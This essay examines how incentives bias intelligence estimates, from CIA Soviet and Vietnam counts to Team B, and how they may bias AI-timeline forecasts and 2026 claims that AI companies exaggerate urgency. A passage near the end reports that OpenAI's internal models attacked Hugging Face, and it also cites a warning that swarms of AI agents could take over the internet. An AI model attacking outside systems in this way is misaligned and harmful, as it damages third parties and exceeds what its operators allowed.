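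The CIA's self-interest became more visible after the Soviet test. Its director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the agency's error was only "a few months" (Burr 2009). That was roughly true if measured from mid-1950, a date the agency had called only "remotely possible". Measured from mid-1953, the date it had called most probable, the error was nearly four years, and a senator read that date aloud at the hearing. The CIA had repeated the mid-1953 forecast in a paper of 20 September, three weeks after the explosion.

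### A total with a ceiling

American strategy in Vietnam was to kill or capture enemy fighters faster than the enemy could replace them, so the count of enemy forces, known as the order of battle, also measured whether the strategy was working. The US military command in Saigon (MACV), under General William Westmoreland, produced the count.

Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, found captured documents that contradicted the official count of guerrillas. In one province they differed from it by a factor of ten, according to Latham's *Politicization of Intelligence Reporting*. Adams wrote a memo, and a week later he found it in a folder marked "indefinite hold". CIA's *Comments on the Current Drafts of the Introductory Note and Text*, a later complaint by Adams, lists other unpublished work, including a study with 83 footnotes that estimated 250,000 to 300,000 irregulars, meaning guerrillas and part-time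 militia. MACV also left unpublished a study of its own that found 198,000, compared with its official figure of 112,760.

Adams was less isolated than he later claimed. Ford's *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, a history written for the agency, shows that several colleagues agreed with him, including George Carver, the CIA director's special assistant for Vietnam.

| Date | Source | Enemy forces in South Vietnam |
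|---|---|---|
| July 1966 | National Intelligence Estimate | 285,000–305,000 |
| December 1966 | Adams | 600,000 |
| May 1967 | CIA, to the State Department | About 500,000, perhaps more |
| August 1967 | MACV, to the press | 299,000 |
| August 1967 | MACV, in a private cable | 420,000–431,000 with part-time forces |
| November 1967 | Special National Intelligence Estimate | 188,000–208,000, counting only regular troops and guerrillas |
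| May 1968 | US military | 280,000–330,000 |
| May 1968 | CIA | 450,000–600,000 |

The private cable came from General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's deputy, who wanted to leave out the part-time forces because "we have been projecting an image of success" and reporters would draw a "gloomy conclusion" from a higher total. Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who ran MACV's order-of-battle section, told George Allen of the CIA that he personally accepted the figure of 500,000 but that "we have to stay within a total figure of 300,000". Robert Komer, a senior civilian under Westmoreland, told Carver that the true figure was "beside the point". Ford was a career CIA officer and a friend of several people in this dispute, so his praise for the agency's analysts calls for some caution, but the officers' own words are harder to discount.

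MACV had an argument for leaving out part-time village defenders, since they are difficult to count, the evidence about them was thin, and its officers thought they mattered little in battle. People can reasonably disagree about whether to call a teenager who sets traps a soldier. But a dispute about definitions would normally produce two totals with different labels. MACV's officers instead fixed the total first and then left out whatever would push it over the limit. According to Allen, Colonel Daniel Graham, who defended the limit in the negotiations, said years later that "of course" he had not believed it.

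The original undercount came largely from poor data. MACV relied on South Vietnamese officials and made little use of intercepted radio messages, and Allen wrote that its estimate of irregulars was still a guess his own team had made in early 1962. MACV kept the low number after better evidence arrived because it had to show progress. In the missile gap, the Air Force had benefited from a high estimate, so knowing that an estimate comes from the military does not tell us whether it is likely to be too high or too low.

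In September 1967 Carver flew to Saigon to settle the dispute and reported that MACV was stonewalling. After three days he gave in. Some participants recalled that the CIA's director, Richard Helms, ordered him to compromise, but Carver denied it, and Ford found no such order in the files. Helms said in 1992 that the agency had needed agreed figures and that "it didn't mean a damn" which ones. Helms was already fighting the military over whether the bombing of North Vietnam was working. The CIA therefore endorsed a number that many of its analysts thought wrong, although it had no stake of its own in making the enemy force look small.

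The White House could have ignored the CIA's count, but leaders often want intelligence agencies to support their policies publicly. *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (Rovner, 2008) explains that this support is unusually persuasive because the agencies hold secrets, so a leader committed to a controversial policy has a strong incentive to press for it. In January 1968, Helms briefed Congress using the lower estimates, according to Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of December 21*.

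The CIA's Saigon station had meanwhile warned three times that the enemy was preparing an all-out offensive. Carver forwarded the most detailed warning to the White House with a note saying its assumptions seemed questionable. The Tet Offensive began on 30 January 1968, and within two days enemy units had attacked 39 of South Vietnam's 44 provincial capitals.

Carver briefed President Johnson in person on 27 March. In Latham's version, he was a newly appointed analyst who expected to ruin his career by giving the president the higher estimates. Johnson grew "darker and darker of visage" but then thanked him, and four days later announced a halt to most of the bombing and his decision not to run again. In Ford's less heroic account, Carver had advised senior officials for years, usually as an optimist, and had agreed to the low count himself. The briefing mattered partly because his listeners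 knew this, but Ford thinks the offensive itself, public opposition and the defection of senior advisers influenced Johnson more.

Johnson's thanks suggest that Carver's fear was exaggerated, though by then Tet had already discredited the good news. Before the offensive, staff had good reason to expect bad news to be unwelcome. In September 1967 Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, asked the CIA for a list of only positive developments. Helms sent one with a note warning that it was not a true picture of the war. According to Allen, Rostow removed the note before giving the list to the president.

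### The missiles that Moscow did build

By 1963 American satellites had settled the argument about the missile gap, and analysts could count Soviet launchers. That October they knew of about 220, finished or under construction. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), reprinted in Foreign Relations of the United States, forecast 250 to 350 working launchers for mid-1965 and 400 to 700 for mid-1969. The analysts also judged that the Soviets did not appear to be trying to match American numbers.

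The Soviet Union had 224 intercontinental missiles in 1965, slightly fewer than forecast. By 1970 it had 1,440, about twice the top of the range forecast for 1969. If the force grew at a steady rate of about 240 missiles a year, it had about 1,200 in 1969, so the extra year explains only part of the gap.

The estimates were slightly high for 1965 and too low for later years, which fits the kind of evidence the analysts had. Satellite photographs of building sites were a good guide to the next two years, because launchers take time to build, but they showed very little about what a government would order after that. For the later years the analysts relied on the slow pace they had seen so far, the cost of a larger force and the growing interest in civilian spending of Khrushchev, who lost power a year later. Overcorrection after an earlier, embarrassing false alarm fits less well, because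 a general habit of estimating low should have made the 1965 figure low too.

The missile gap may still have led analysts to overcorrect. In the 1950s they wrongly assumed that Moscow would build roughly as many missiles as it could. In 1963 they assumed it would keep building at the moderate pace they had observed, and they were wrong again. The lesson they had learned was reasonable, but it described Soviet policy at one moment. Telling overcorrection from honest surprise would take a series of estimates. Analysts who were honestly surprised should raise their forecasts as new silos appear in the photographs, whereas analysts who were overcorrecting would keep explaining the silos away.

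There is little sign that anyone slanted this estimate to persuade the public, because President Kennedy had restricted its circulation. It was also an exception to the longer pattern. Timothy Naftali argues in Cato Unbound's *Misunderstanding the Threat* that the United States systematically overestimated the Soviet threat, except possibly in 1945–48 and 1978–79. He means the threat as a whole, so the government could have undercounted missiles in the 1960s while overrating the danger of attack.

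### Team B

By the mid-1970s critics were citing the missed build-up as proof that the CIA was complacent about Moscow. In 1976 the agency's director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to an experiment that the president's intelligence advisers had pushed for. Panels of outsiders, called Team B, would see the same secret evidence as the agency's own analysts and write competing assessments. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian, led the most influential panel, which assessed Soviet aims. The organisers deliberately chose members who already took a darker view of the Soviet Union than the agencies did. One was Daniel Graham, by then a retired general, who had defended the low count in Vietnam.

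The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints parts of the panel's report. The panel's stated task was to determine "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimates allowed. No panel was asked to make the opposite case. Able people told to argue for something they already believe will usually produce a good case whether or not it is true, so the fact that the panel produced one is weak evidence about Soviet aims. Its specific claims are more informative because they could be checked against later evidence.

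Team B concluded that the agencies had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. It believed Soviet leaders wanted superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war, not just enough weapons to deter one. Its criticism of the agencies' past estimates was partly right, since they had badly underestimated the growth of the Soviet missile force. Team B also had some grounds for its reading of Soviet military thinking, because even the 1963 estimate recorded that, under Soviet doctrine, striking first had enormous advantages. But this did not show that Soviet leaders planned to strike first or expected to survive retaliation.

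The claims about weapons were less accurate. Team B expected about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviets built fewer than half that many. It also found no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound, but suggested that the Soviets might already have secretly deployed one. The Air Force had reasoned similarly in 1961 about missile sites that had not been found.

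Other forecasters of the time also overshot. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) describes intelligence projections of as many as 14,000 warheads on Soviet land-based missiles by the mid-1980s. In the mid-1970s the Soviets had roughly caught up with the American total of 2,200 and were adding about 500 a year. At that rate they would have had some 7,000 a decade later, half the highest projection. The Team B experiment was meant to correct an understatement but contributed to this new overstatement. Rovner counts the Ford administration's handling of it as politicisation, meaning the manipulation of estimates to suit policy.

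### How understatement hides

An observer can detect some of this behaviour by reversing Kaufmann's marks of inflation. MACV, for instance, applied a clear double standard when it rejected higher counts of irregulars as poorly supported but kept a figure that began as a guess. But while someone who exaggerates has to make a claim that critics can examine, people can understate a danger by saying nothing. An observer therefore often has to look for something that is missing.

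| Sign of deflation | Example | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | The CIA's estimates office wrote about 80 estimates in 1946–49, none of them devoted to the Soviet bomb | Whether anyone has published a forecast on the question at all |
| Shelved reports | Adams's memo and MACV's own study of irregulars | Very little, until a leak, a lawsuit or a resignation |
| Capped totals | MACV's limit of 300,000 | Whether the total stays still while its parts change, and whether it fits other figures |
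| Demands for certainty before warning | MACV's refusal to give any number for part-time forces | Whether reassuring figures have to meet the same standard |

Each of these can have an innocent cause. Steury thinks the estimates office may have neglected the bomb because the Berlin blockade and other crises seemed more urgent. An editor may also shelve a report because it is bad. Shelving alarming reports while releasing reassuring ones of similar quality would suggest a motive, but outsiders can rarely make that comparison at the time. Much of the evidence about Vietnam became public only through Westmoreland's libel suit against the broadcaster CBS, which, as Moïse notes, went to trial in late 1984.

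Demanding certainty is the form of understatement easiest to mistake for good science. R. Jack Smith, who headed the CIA's analysts in 1967, defended leaving the irregulars uncounted because the evidence was "spongy". That is a fair objection to a precise number, but not to a wide range. CIA's *The 'Order of Battle' Problem*, a comparison drawn up after Tet, lists the self-defence forces in the agreed estimate as "unquantified". The estimate's total of 299,000 to 334,000 is exactly the sum of the other rows, so leaving them blank had the same effect as counting them as zero. By May 1968 the CIA was willing to estimate the irregulars at 90,000 to 140,000.

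Caveats are also a poor guide to whether an estimate has been distorted. In the Iraq case, officials inflated the public version of an estimate partly by removing its doubts. The November 1967 estimate on Vietnam kept its caveats, including an admission in the body of the text that the enemy's whole organisation was "considerably greater" than the military total. But the low numbers were at the front, where busy officials would see them. An earlier estimate on Vietnam had changed more openly. In February 1963 analysts drafted a warning that the struggle would be "protracted and costly" at best. The CIA's director, John McCone, sent it back and told them to consult senior policymakers. In the April version they wrote that "the situation is improving", shortly before it became much worse.

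A capped total is the easiest of these signs to catch, because it can be checked against other numbers. After Tet, MACV put the attacking force at 77,000 and reported killing 38,600 of them. A CIA officer applied the usual ratio of three wounded for every two killed, which brings the total killed and wounded to 96,500, more than the whole force. In late March a general told Johnson's outside advisers that the enemy had suffered a crushing defeat. Arthur Goldberg, a former Supreme Court justice, compared the claimed losses with the official count of enemy troops and asked, "Who, then, are we fighting?"

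## How rewards distort forecasts: models and measurements

Historical cases can show that an estimate was wrong and who gained from the error, but they rarely show how the prospect of gain led to it. Researchers have built two simple models of how this happens and tested both on large collections of real estimates. In one, an analyst slants a report to keep a job, and in the other, a forecaster shifts a probability to get credit sooner. Neither needs a political agenda or a financial stake in the answer. A third study measures how far judgements go wrong when nobody has an obvious reason to slant them.

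### Telling readers what they already believe

Pandering means shading a report towards what its reader already believes, in order to seem competent. The economist Latham, who cites the Vietnam dispute as an example, models it with a president and an intelligence director. The president needs to know whether the Soviet threat is high or low, and the director investigates and reports one or the other. A perfect director always discovers the truth and reports it. An ordinary director is right more often than not and can misreport what he or she finds. The president wants to keep a perfect director but cannot tell which kind is in the job, while an ordinary director wants only to keep the job.

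Suppose the president thinks there is an 80% chance that the threat is high. The president then expects a perfect director to report "high" 80% of the time, but expects an honest ordinary director, who is right 70% of the time, to report it only 62% of the time. That 62% is the sum of the 56% of cases in which the threat is high and the director is right (0.8 × 0.7) and the 6% in which the threat is low and the director is wrong (0.2 × 0.3).

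An alarming report is therefore better evidence than a reassuring one that the director is perfect. If the president first thinks perfect and ordinary directors equally likely, a report of "high" raises the chance that the director is perfect to 56%, and a report of "low" cuts it to 34%. This inference is reasonable, because anyone who is fairly sure of something has some reason to doubt a source who contradicts it. But it gives an ordinary director who finds that the threat is low a reason to report that it is high.

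Two things discourage the director from pandering. The president expects some pandering, so an alarming report does less for a director's reputation as ordinary directors make more of them. The truth may also come out, perhaps through a defector, and the president would then know that a director whose report was wrong is not a perfect one. The table applies Latham's equations to the same example, assuming that the director starts with no view about the threat and that the chance of keeping the job rises in proportion to reputation.

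| Chance that the truth comes out before the president decides whether to keep the director | Share of "low" findings that an ordinary director reports as "high" | How often the president expects an ordinary director to report "high" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47% | 80% |
| 25% | 28% | 73% |
| 50% | None | 62% |

If the truth never comes out, ordinary directors falsely report "high" for nearly half of their reassuring findings. At that rate, they report "high" exactly as often as perfect directors would, and another false alarm would gain them nothing. Once the chance of exposure passes about 48%, honesty is safer. If the president thinks the threat is unlikely, the incentive reverses and ordinary directors hide alarming findings.

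Latham also considers a director who wants the president to make the right decision. This director has more reason to be honest, but only if the report could affect that decision. In the example, a president who was 90% sure of the threat would still think it more likely than not after reading a reassuring report. An honest, reassuring report would then affect only the director's prospects, so even this director has little reason to risk writing one.

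Much of this applies to AI timelines. An analyst may work for an executive, a donor or a minister who already has firm views about when AGI will arrive, and nobody may be able to check an estimate for 2040 while the analyst still has the job. The model implies that such an estimate will be more distorted than a forecast of what AI will do next year. The direction of the distortion depends on what the reader believes, so it won't necessarily be towards early dates. The model fits less well when a forecaster publishes for readers who disagree with one another, because no single estimate will please them all. It also fits less well for the forecasters who make their names by contradicting the majority.

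### Seven presidents and 317 estimates

If intelligence agencies pander, presidents with a darker view of the Soviet Union should have received estimates that erred further on the high side. To test this, Latham collected 317 estimates of Soviet bombers, land-based missiles and submarine missiles from Top Secret reports, which Latham's October 2012 slides date to 1956–1988. Some estimates were for the current year and others were forecasts. Latham measured each error as the estimate minus the true number, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reconstructed after the Cold War.

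Latham measured the hawkishness of the seven presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan in two ways. The first was a standard left–right score that political scientists calculate from the positions presidents take on votes in Congress. This score is a rough guide, because a president can be liberal at home and hawkish abroad, and because alarming reports might make a president more hawkish. The second measure avoids both problems by using defence speeches that each president gave before receiving secret briefings. It compares the wording of these speeches with that of the most liberal and most conservative tenths of the House of Representatives in defence debates. On this measure, Johnson was the most dovish and Reagan the most hawkish.

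Both measures gave similar results. When a president was more hawkish by one standard deviation, a typical distance from the average, estimates were about 60 weapons higher for each type. The effect was stronger for forecasts than for estimates of the current year, about four times as strong on the voting measure. The model predicts this if forecasts are harder to check, but the evidence for this difference is weaker, because one this large would arise by chance almost one time in ten.

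Latham then tried to rule out other explanations. Presidents are unlikely to have ordered false figures to persuade the public, because almost nobody outside the White House and the military leadership saw these reports. The effect also doesn't seem to come from presidents appointing like-minded directors. Before 1977, new presidents did not replace the director on taking office, and the effect was at least as large in those years. International tension is harder to dismiss, since it might both help hawks win elections and make analysts nervous. When Latham allowed for tension, as measured by the Bulletin's Doomsday Clock, the effect shrank by about a third.

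The main weakness is that the 317 errors come from only seven presidents, and all the errors under one president share the same hawkishness score. When Latham averages each president's errors, more hawkish presidents still tend to have higher averages, but seven data points are too few to rule out chance.

Eisenhower's intelligence agencies overestimated Soviet forces by more, on average, than those of any other president. Yet agencies that wanted to please him should have given him lower numbers, because he doubted the missile gap and the speech-based measure ranks him as the third most dovish president. When Latham measures errors as percentages, which gives more weight to the small Soviet forces of the 1950s, the speech-based measure no longer predicts the errors reliably unless Latham leaves out Eisenhower. Latham argues that fear of the Soviet Union was then at its height and that American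 spy planes had only just begun to fly over the country. Those are fair reasons to treat the period separately, but removing the largest exception to a theory will usually make the theory look better.

The test therefore makes it plausible that pandering added to the errors, but it cannot show that any particular estimate was pandering. Its figure of 60 weapons also cannot be converted into years of AI progress.

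### The attraction of being right early

Forecasting tournaments try to remove the incentive to misreport by grading forecasts with a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they actually believe. Under a common rule, the penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 30% gets a penalty of 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't.

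*Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) shows that this guarantee fails when an event has no scheduled date and the forecaster prefers early rewards to late ones. Suppose forecasters in a tournament predict whether an AI system will pass some test by the end of 2030. If a system passes in 2028, the organisers can score the forecasts that year. If none passes, they have to wait until the deadline. An impatient forecaster cares more about the early score, which is possible only if a system passes.

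The forecaster's best report is then

G = (p + qr) / (1 + qr)

where G is the probability that the forecaster should report to get the best result, p is the probability that the forecaster really believes, q is the part of p that comes from the event happening early, and r is the extra value of an early reward. If r is 0.5, a point scored early is worth one and a half times as much as a point scored at the deadline.

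A forecaster might see a 30% chance that a system will pass by 2030, made up of a 20% chance in 2028 and a 10% chance in 2030. If r is 0.5, the 20% counts as 30%, so "yes" has a weight of 0.40 instead of 0.30, while "no" keeps its weight of 0.70. The best report is then 0.40 divided by 1.10, or about 36%. It would be 30% if the forecaster were perfectly patient or if the event could not happen early.

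The same impatience distorts forecasts of dates. Hoga and Lehmann prove that, under a common scoring rule, an impatient forecaster does best by reporting a probability that the event will happen by each date that is at least as high as the one they believe. Suppose someone thinks AGI will arrive within 20 years and considers every moment in that period equally likely. Their honest median is 10 years away. If they value rewards 5% less for each year of delay, their best report under Hoga and Lehmann's formula has a median of about seven and a half years.

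To find out whether people respond to this incentive, Hoga and Lehmann examined Metaculus, an online platform that awards reputation points for accurate forecasts. They sorted its yes-or-no questions by hand into two kinds. In 775 of them, the answer was due on a scheduled date, as with an election. In 798, the event could happen at any time before a deadline, so only a "yes" could be confirmed early. They then compared how 202 active forecasters did on each kind.

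| How often the events happened | Average forecast if scheduled | Average forecast if unscheduled |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32.9% | 36.4% |
| 70% | About 70% | 79% |

The resemblance between 36.4% and the worked example is a coincidence. The evidence for the effect is the gap between the two kinds of question, which was 3.5 percentage points for the less likely events and about 9 for the more likely ones. The gap remained when the researchers compared each forecaster only with themselves and adjusted for topic, since many scheduled questions were about elections and many unscheduled ones about technology or war. There were also 197 questions that could be settled early only as "no", such as whether a team would win a tournament. Impatience should push those forecasts down, and they were lower on average, though the pattern was less clear.

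Hoga and Lehmann cannot fully rule out that the effect comes from some ordinary mental habit that applies only to unscheduled events. They also warn against assuming that the effect is the same size elsewhere. Half of the forecasts were made no more than 118 days ahead, and few were made more than a year ahead. Hoga and Lehmann expect longer-range forecasts to be more distorted, but most of the long-range questions on Metaculus have not yet been settled.

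The direction of the bias does apply to AGI, because AGI could arrive early but nobody can rule it out early. Someone who predicts it and is soon proved right will get attention at once, while someone who says it will take until 2050 has to wait decades for any credit. Critics of AI face the same temptation when they predict a sudden event, such as a crash in the value of AI companies. The incentive is weak when a forecaster names a near deadline, because people would see that the forecast had failed almost as soon as they could have seen it succeed. It is stronger for forecasts that run for decades, especially if the forecaster expects people to remember the correct predictions and forget the others.

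As a remedy, Hoga and Lehmann prefer to ask whether the event will have happened by a fixed date, and to give no reward until then. This works for a tournament, although a reward due in 2045 may be too distant to motivate anyone. Nobody can stop an audience from giving a public figure credit early, so the remedy does not work for reputation.

### Errors without a motive

Impatience and pandering are harder to detect because people with no reason to slant an estimate often make errors that don't cancel out. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Jeffrey Friedman collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 national security officials, mostly military officers, at defence colleges in Europe and North America. They gave the probability that statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. A smaller set of questions required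 forecasts.

Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. The officials were too confident in both directions, but more so when they thought a statement was true.

Jeffrey Friedman checked that this lean did not come from the choice of statements. Half of one group estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to about 100%. Across 280 such questions, the sum averaged 110%, and it exceeded 100% in 244 cases. The officials seem to have found it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false.

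Security officials have strong professional reasons to estimate probabilities well, although little depended on their survey answers. Members of the public who took one of the same surveys were about as overconfident. After the officials spent two minutes reading about earlier groups' mistakes, their average squared-error penalty fell from 0.291 to 0.274, still worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Their overconfidence looks more like a habit than a response to rewards, since the public shares it and a short briefing can reduce it.

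A habit of agreeing with the question cannot alone explain what Hoga and Lehmann found. It should have raised forecasts on scheduled questions too, but Metaculus forecasters judged those well. In a small set of unscheduled questions that asked whether something would *not* happen, forecasts were too low. Impatience would have this effect, whereas a habit of agreeing would have made the forecasts too high.

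The lean towards "yes" means that the choice of question can bias a survey on AI timelines, even if every respondent is sincere. People may give too high a figure when asked for the chance that AGI will arrive by 2030, and also when asked for the chance that AI progress will stall by 2030. Asking only the first question would then make AGI look nearer, while asking only the second would make it look further off. Asking half the respondents for the chance that AGI arrives by 2030, and the other half for the chance that it doesn't, would reveal the problem.

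The officials' degree of overconfidence may not carry over to AI forecasters. The officials answered 30 to 40 questions in one sitting, whereas some AI forecasters spend months on a single model. Careful work can even produce the opposite error. Jeffrey Friedman cites an analysis of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were less confident than they should have been.

### When an honest person should warn

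A person can also raise an alarm about something they think unlikely without distorting anything. Suppose that failing to warn of a real danger does nine times as much harm as a false alarm. If the chance of the danger is 10%, the expected harm is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 from staying silent and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from warning, so 10% is the threshold above which it is better to warn.

*Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025), which sets out a way to issue and grade hazard warnings, gives the general rule for when to warn. The threshold probability is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a miss. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, people should warn when the probability reaches 25%, and if it is four times as bad, at 20%.

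Someone who follows this rule will often be wrong. If every danger they warn about has exactly a 10% chance of happening, nine warnings in ten will be false alarms, and all ten will have been justified. To tell whether someone exaggerated, we therefore need to know the probabilities they gave as well as their record of false alarms. The framework's scoring weights the two errors in the same way, so at a threshold of 20% a miss loses 0.8 points and a false alarm loses 0.2.

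The rule also explains why a careful planner might pay more attention to an early date than to the median. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) makes this point about rain. Someone whose precautions cost a tenth of the loss they would prevent should act if the chance of rain is more than 10%, even though it will probably stay dry. The same person would prepare for the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving. Toby Ord uses the same reasoning in his example of a mayor who prepares for a volcano that probably won't erupt.

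Caution still belongs in the plans, not in the stated probability. Hoga and Lehmann suspect that experts who overstate a risk are often protecting themselves, since failing to predict a disaster damages an expert's reputation more than raising a false alarm.

The rule is hard to apply to AGI because people disagree about the losses involved. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), a mathematical model of when analysts should raise an alert, assumes that the analyst weighs losses as the person acting on the warning would. An AI company or safety organisation that warns the public should likewise count the public's losses from a false alarm, including wasted money and delayed benefits, as well as its own.

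The same model assumes that the crisis will come eventually, so an alert can be premature but never false. Many people who warn about AGI also assume that it will arrive eventually. If they are right, the assumption is fair, but it makes their warnings very hard to refute, and a premature warning still has a downside. The model requires every alert to have some downside for the analyst, who would otherwise issue one immediately.

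Two people can therefore agree on the probability and still act in opposite ways. Suppose both see a 20% chance of AGI by 2029. One thinks that being unprepared would be nine times as bad as preparing too early, and starts warning people. The other thinks the two mistakes would be equally bad, which puts the threshold for warning people at 50%, and tells them not to worry yet. Neither is distorting the forecast unless they misstate the 20%.

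## The view that AI companies and safety organisations exaggerate urgency

In July 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety organisation, published the essay *The AI Timelines Scam*. It opens with an unnamed AI organisation that thought AGI would probably arrive within 20 years. The organisation kept many of its reasons secret, saying that publishing them would help others build AGI even sooner. A colleague of Taylor's called this a really good lie, because nobody could disprove it.

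Taylor argued that people in AI were under pressure to name early dates. One reason was that projects promising results soon are easier to fund. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted a simulated human brain within ten years. His Human Brain Project later won one of the largest research grants in European history, but the simulation had not been achieved by 2019. Another reason was fear of rivals. Taylor cited the missile gap and an ambitious Japanese computing project that alarmed Americans into spending more on AI in the 1980s. Researchers who spoke publicly about the limits of current methods, such as the psychologist Gary Marcus, met hostility from colleagues who shared many of their doubts.

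Some of these examples are weaker than they look. Taylor called the missile gap a lie by the Air Force, but the Army and Navy, which stood to lose from a high estimate, overestimated the Soviet force too. One researcher Taylor quoted about Marcus replied that the quotation was slightly out of context, and another reader thought Marcus had annoyed people by claiming credit for ideas. "Scam" is also a strong word for a bias that may be sincere. Taylor answered that a pyramid scheme works the same way whether or not the person running it knows it is a lie. The charge therefore covers both motivated reasoning and deliberate misreporting.

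One reader raised the more serious objection that someone could write an equally convincing essay about pressure to name late dates. In 2019 many prominent researchers thought AGI was far off, and some feared that the field would lose its funding because of hype. Six years later, another reader from the original discussion conceded that the "boosters" of 2019, whatever their incentives, had been "directionally correct" about how much AI would matter.

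### What each motive predicts

Taylor treats the pressure towards early dates as a single force, but the accusations made in 2026 involve several motives. Each would have slightly different effects, and some don't require an early date.

| Alleged motive | What companies should say if it is at work | What would count against it | Does it need an early date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attracting investors | AGI is close, especially while the company is raising money | Investors who dislike the message, or the same message when no money is at stake | Yes |
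| Selling the product by calling it dangerous | Our AI is frighteningly capable | Disclosures that make the company look careless | No |
| Regulatory capture | The danger calls for rules, of a kind that large companies can easily afford | Support for rules that bind the largest companies hardest | Only near enough to justify legislating now |
| Winning government support | A foreign rival is close behind, so the state should pay or keep out of the way | Calls to slow down the company's own country | Yes |

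### Attracting investors

An investor who wants a 10% annual return values a profit due in 2030 at about 2.6 times the same profit due in 2040. A company raising money to build AGI therefore benefits if investors expect AGI soon, even if they already believe it will come eventually.

Urgency is also easier to exaggerate when nobody can say exactly what AGI is. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that definitions mostly serve the financial interests of whoever offers them. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined it as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hanna and Bender are right that a vague definition makes it easy to promise an early date, but it also lets skeptics put the date off indefinitely.

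The timing of the 2026 warnings looked suspicious to many people because Amodei first called for a slower pace on 12 September, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to commercial ambition, writing that "He is not worried enough to delay going public." This is a fair challenge, but Amodei argues in the November essay that a careful company can move its competitors towards better practices, and has more influence if it leads the industry. Someone who believed this would want the money whether or not they were worried. The belief is also very convenient for the head of a company, which is what we would expect of motivated reasoning. The listing fits both explanations, so it does little to help us choose between them.

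Randall (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*, reported that both companies were urging a slowdown in September, but that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a stock market debut "ill-advised" while Anthropic sought a valuation of $2 trillion. A plan to sell shares therefore cannot explain why both gave the same warning. Amodei also continued his warnings after Anthropic began trading on 19 November, publishing a more demanding set of proposals eleven days later. This evidence weakens the theory that the share sale motivated the warnings, but doesn't refute it, because private companies also need investors and listed ones still care about their share price.

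The fundraising theory also assumes that investors like to hear about danger, but reports disagree on whether they do. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, found the prospect of an AI apocalypse "surprisingly bullish". But according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic CEO整天神神叨叨，投资人受不了了*, a Chinese business report from before the listing, some investors wanted Amodei to talk less about AI destroying the world and more about how it would make money. Amodei responded coolly and insisted on putting safety first. The two reports are compatible if investors like the growth that AI companies promise and tolerate the warnings that come with it. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) noted that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion even though its prospectus mentioned existential risks. The warnings evidently did not ruin the sale, but this does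 not show that they caused it.

### Selling the product by calling it dangerous

Critics use the word "criti-hype" for warnings that double as praise. A warning that a program might end civilisation also implies that it is capable of routine work, such as handling a customer's invoices. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, described "existential risk" as Anthropic's marketing department.

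The editor Kirsten Korosec offered a milder version of this view in a TechCrunch discussion reported in 凤凰网科技's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026). Korosec suggested that companies may be showing off unintentionally when they describe models breaking through their limits, since nobody fears losing control of a weak model. Korosec accepted that many researchers and executives are probably worried, and argued only that the warnings also suit their business. This is plausible but almost impossible to test, because if it is right, sincere and cynical companies would give the same warnings.

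Korosec's colleague Sean O'Kane pointed out that some of the recent disclosures did not look like polished publicity. OpenAI's internal models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which suggested that the company did not fully understand how its own systems behaved. That would not reassure a bank deciding whether to give an AI agent access to its accounts. Such incidents count against the idea that companies stage their warnings for customers, though an investor might still see them as proof that the models are powerful.

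Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that technology companies spent years cultivating the image of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that "they now seem to believe this myth themselves". If so, their exaggeration would be sincere. Ball also observes that the warnings are old, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, so the idea did not begin as a way to sell their products.

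Criti-hype explains claims that AI is powerful better than it explains early dates. A company selling a product wants customers to think it is already powerful, and promising something far better next year might persuade them to wait. According to Trent, Amodei did attach a date to one of his September warnings, saying that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Readers can check by September 2027 whether this happened, but Amodei said only that it "could" happen, so a year without such an attack would not prove him wrong.

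### Regulatory capture

The economic argument for capture is that fixed compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones. A compulsory audit that costs $10 million would take half the money of a startup that has raised $20 million, but only 0.02% of the revenue of a company that brings in $50 billion. VandeHei and Allen reported that David Sacks made this point about Amodei's November plan, calling its requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". Trent similarly complained that "frontier", the industry's term for the most advanced models, "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat".

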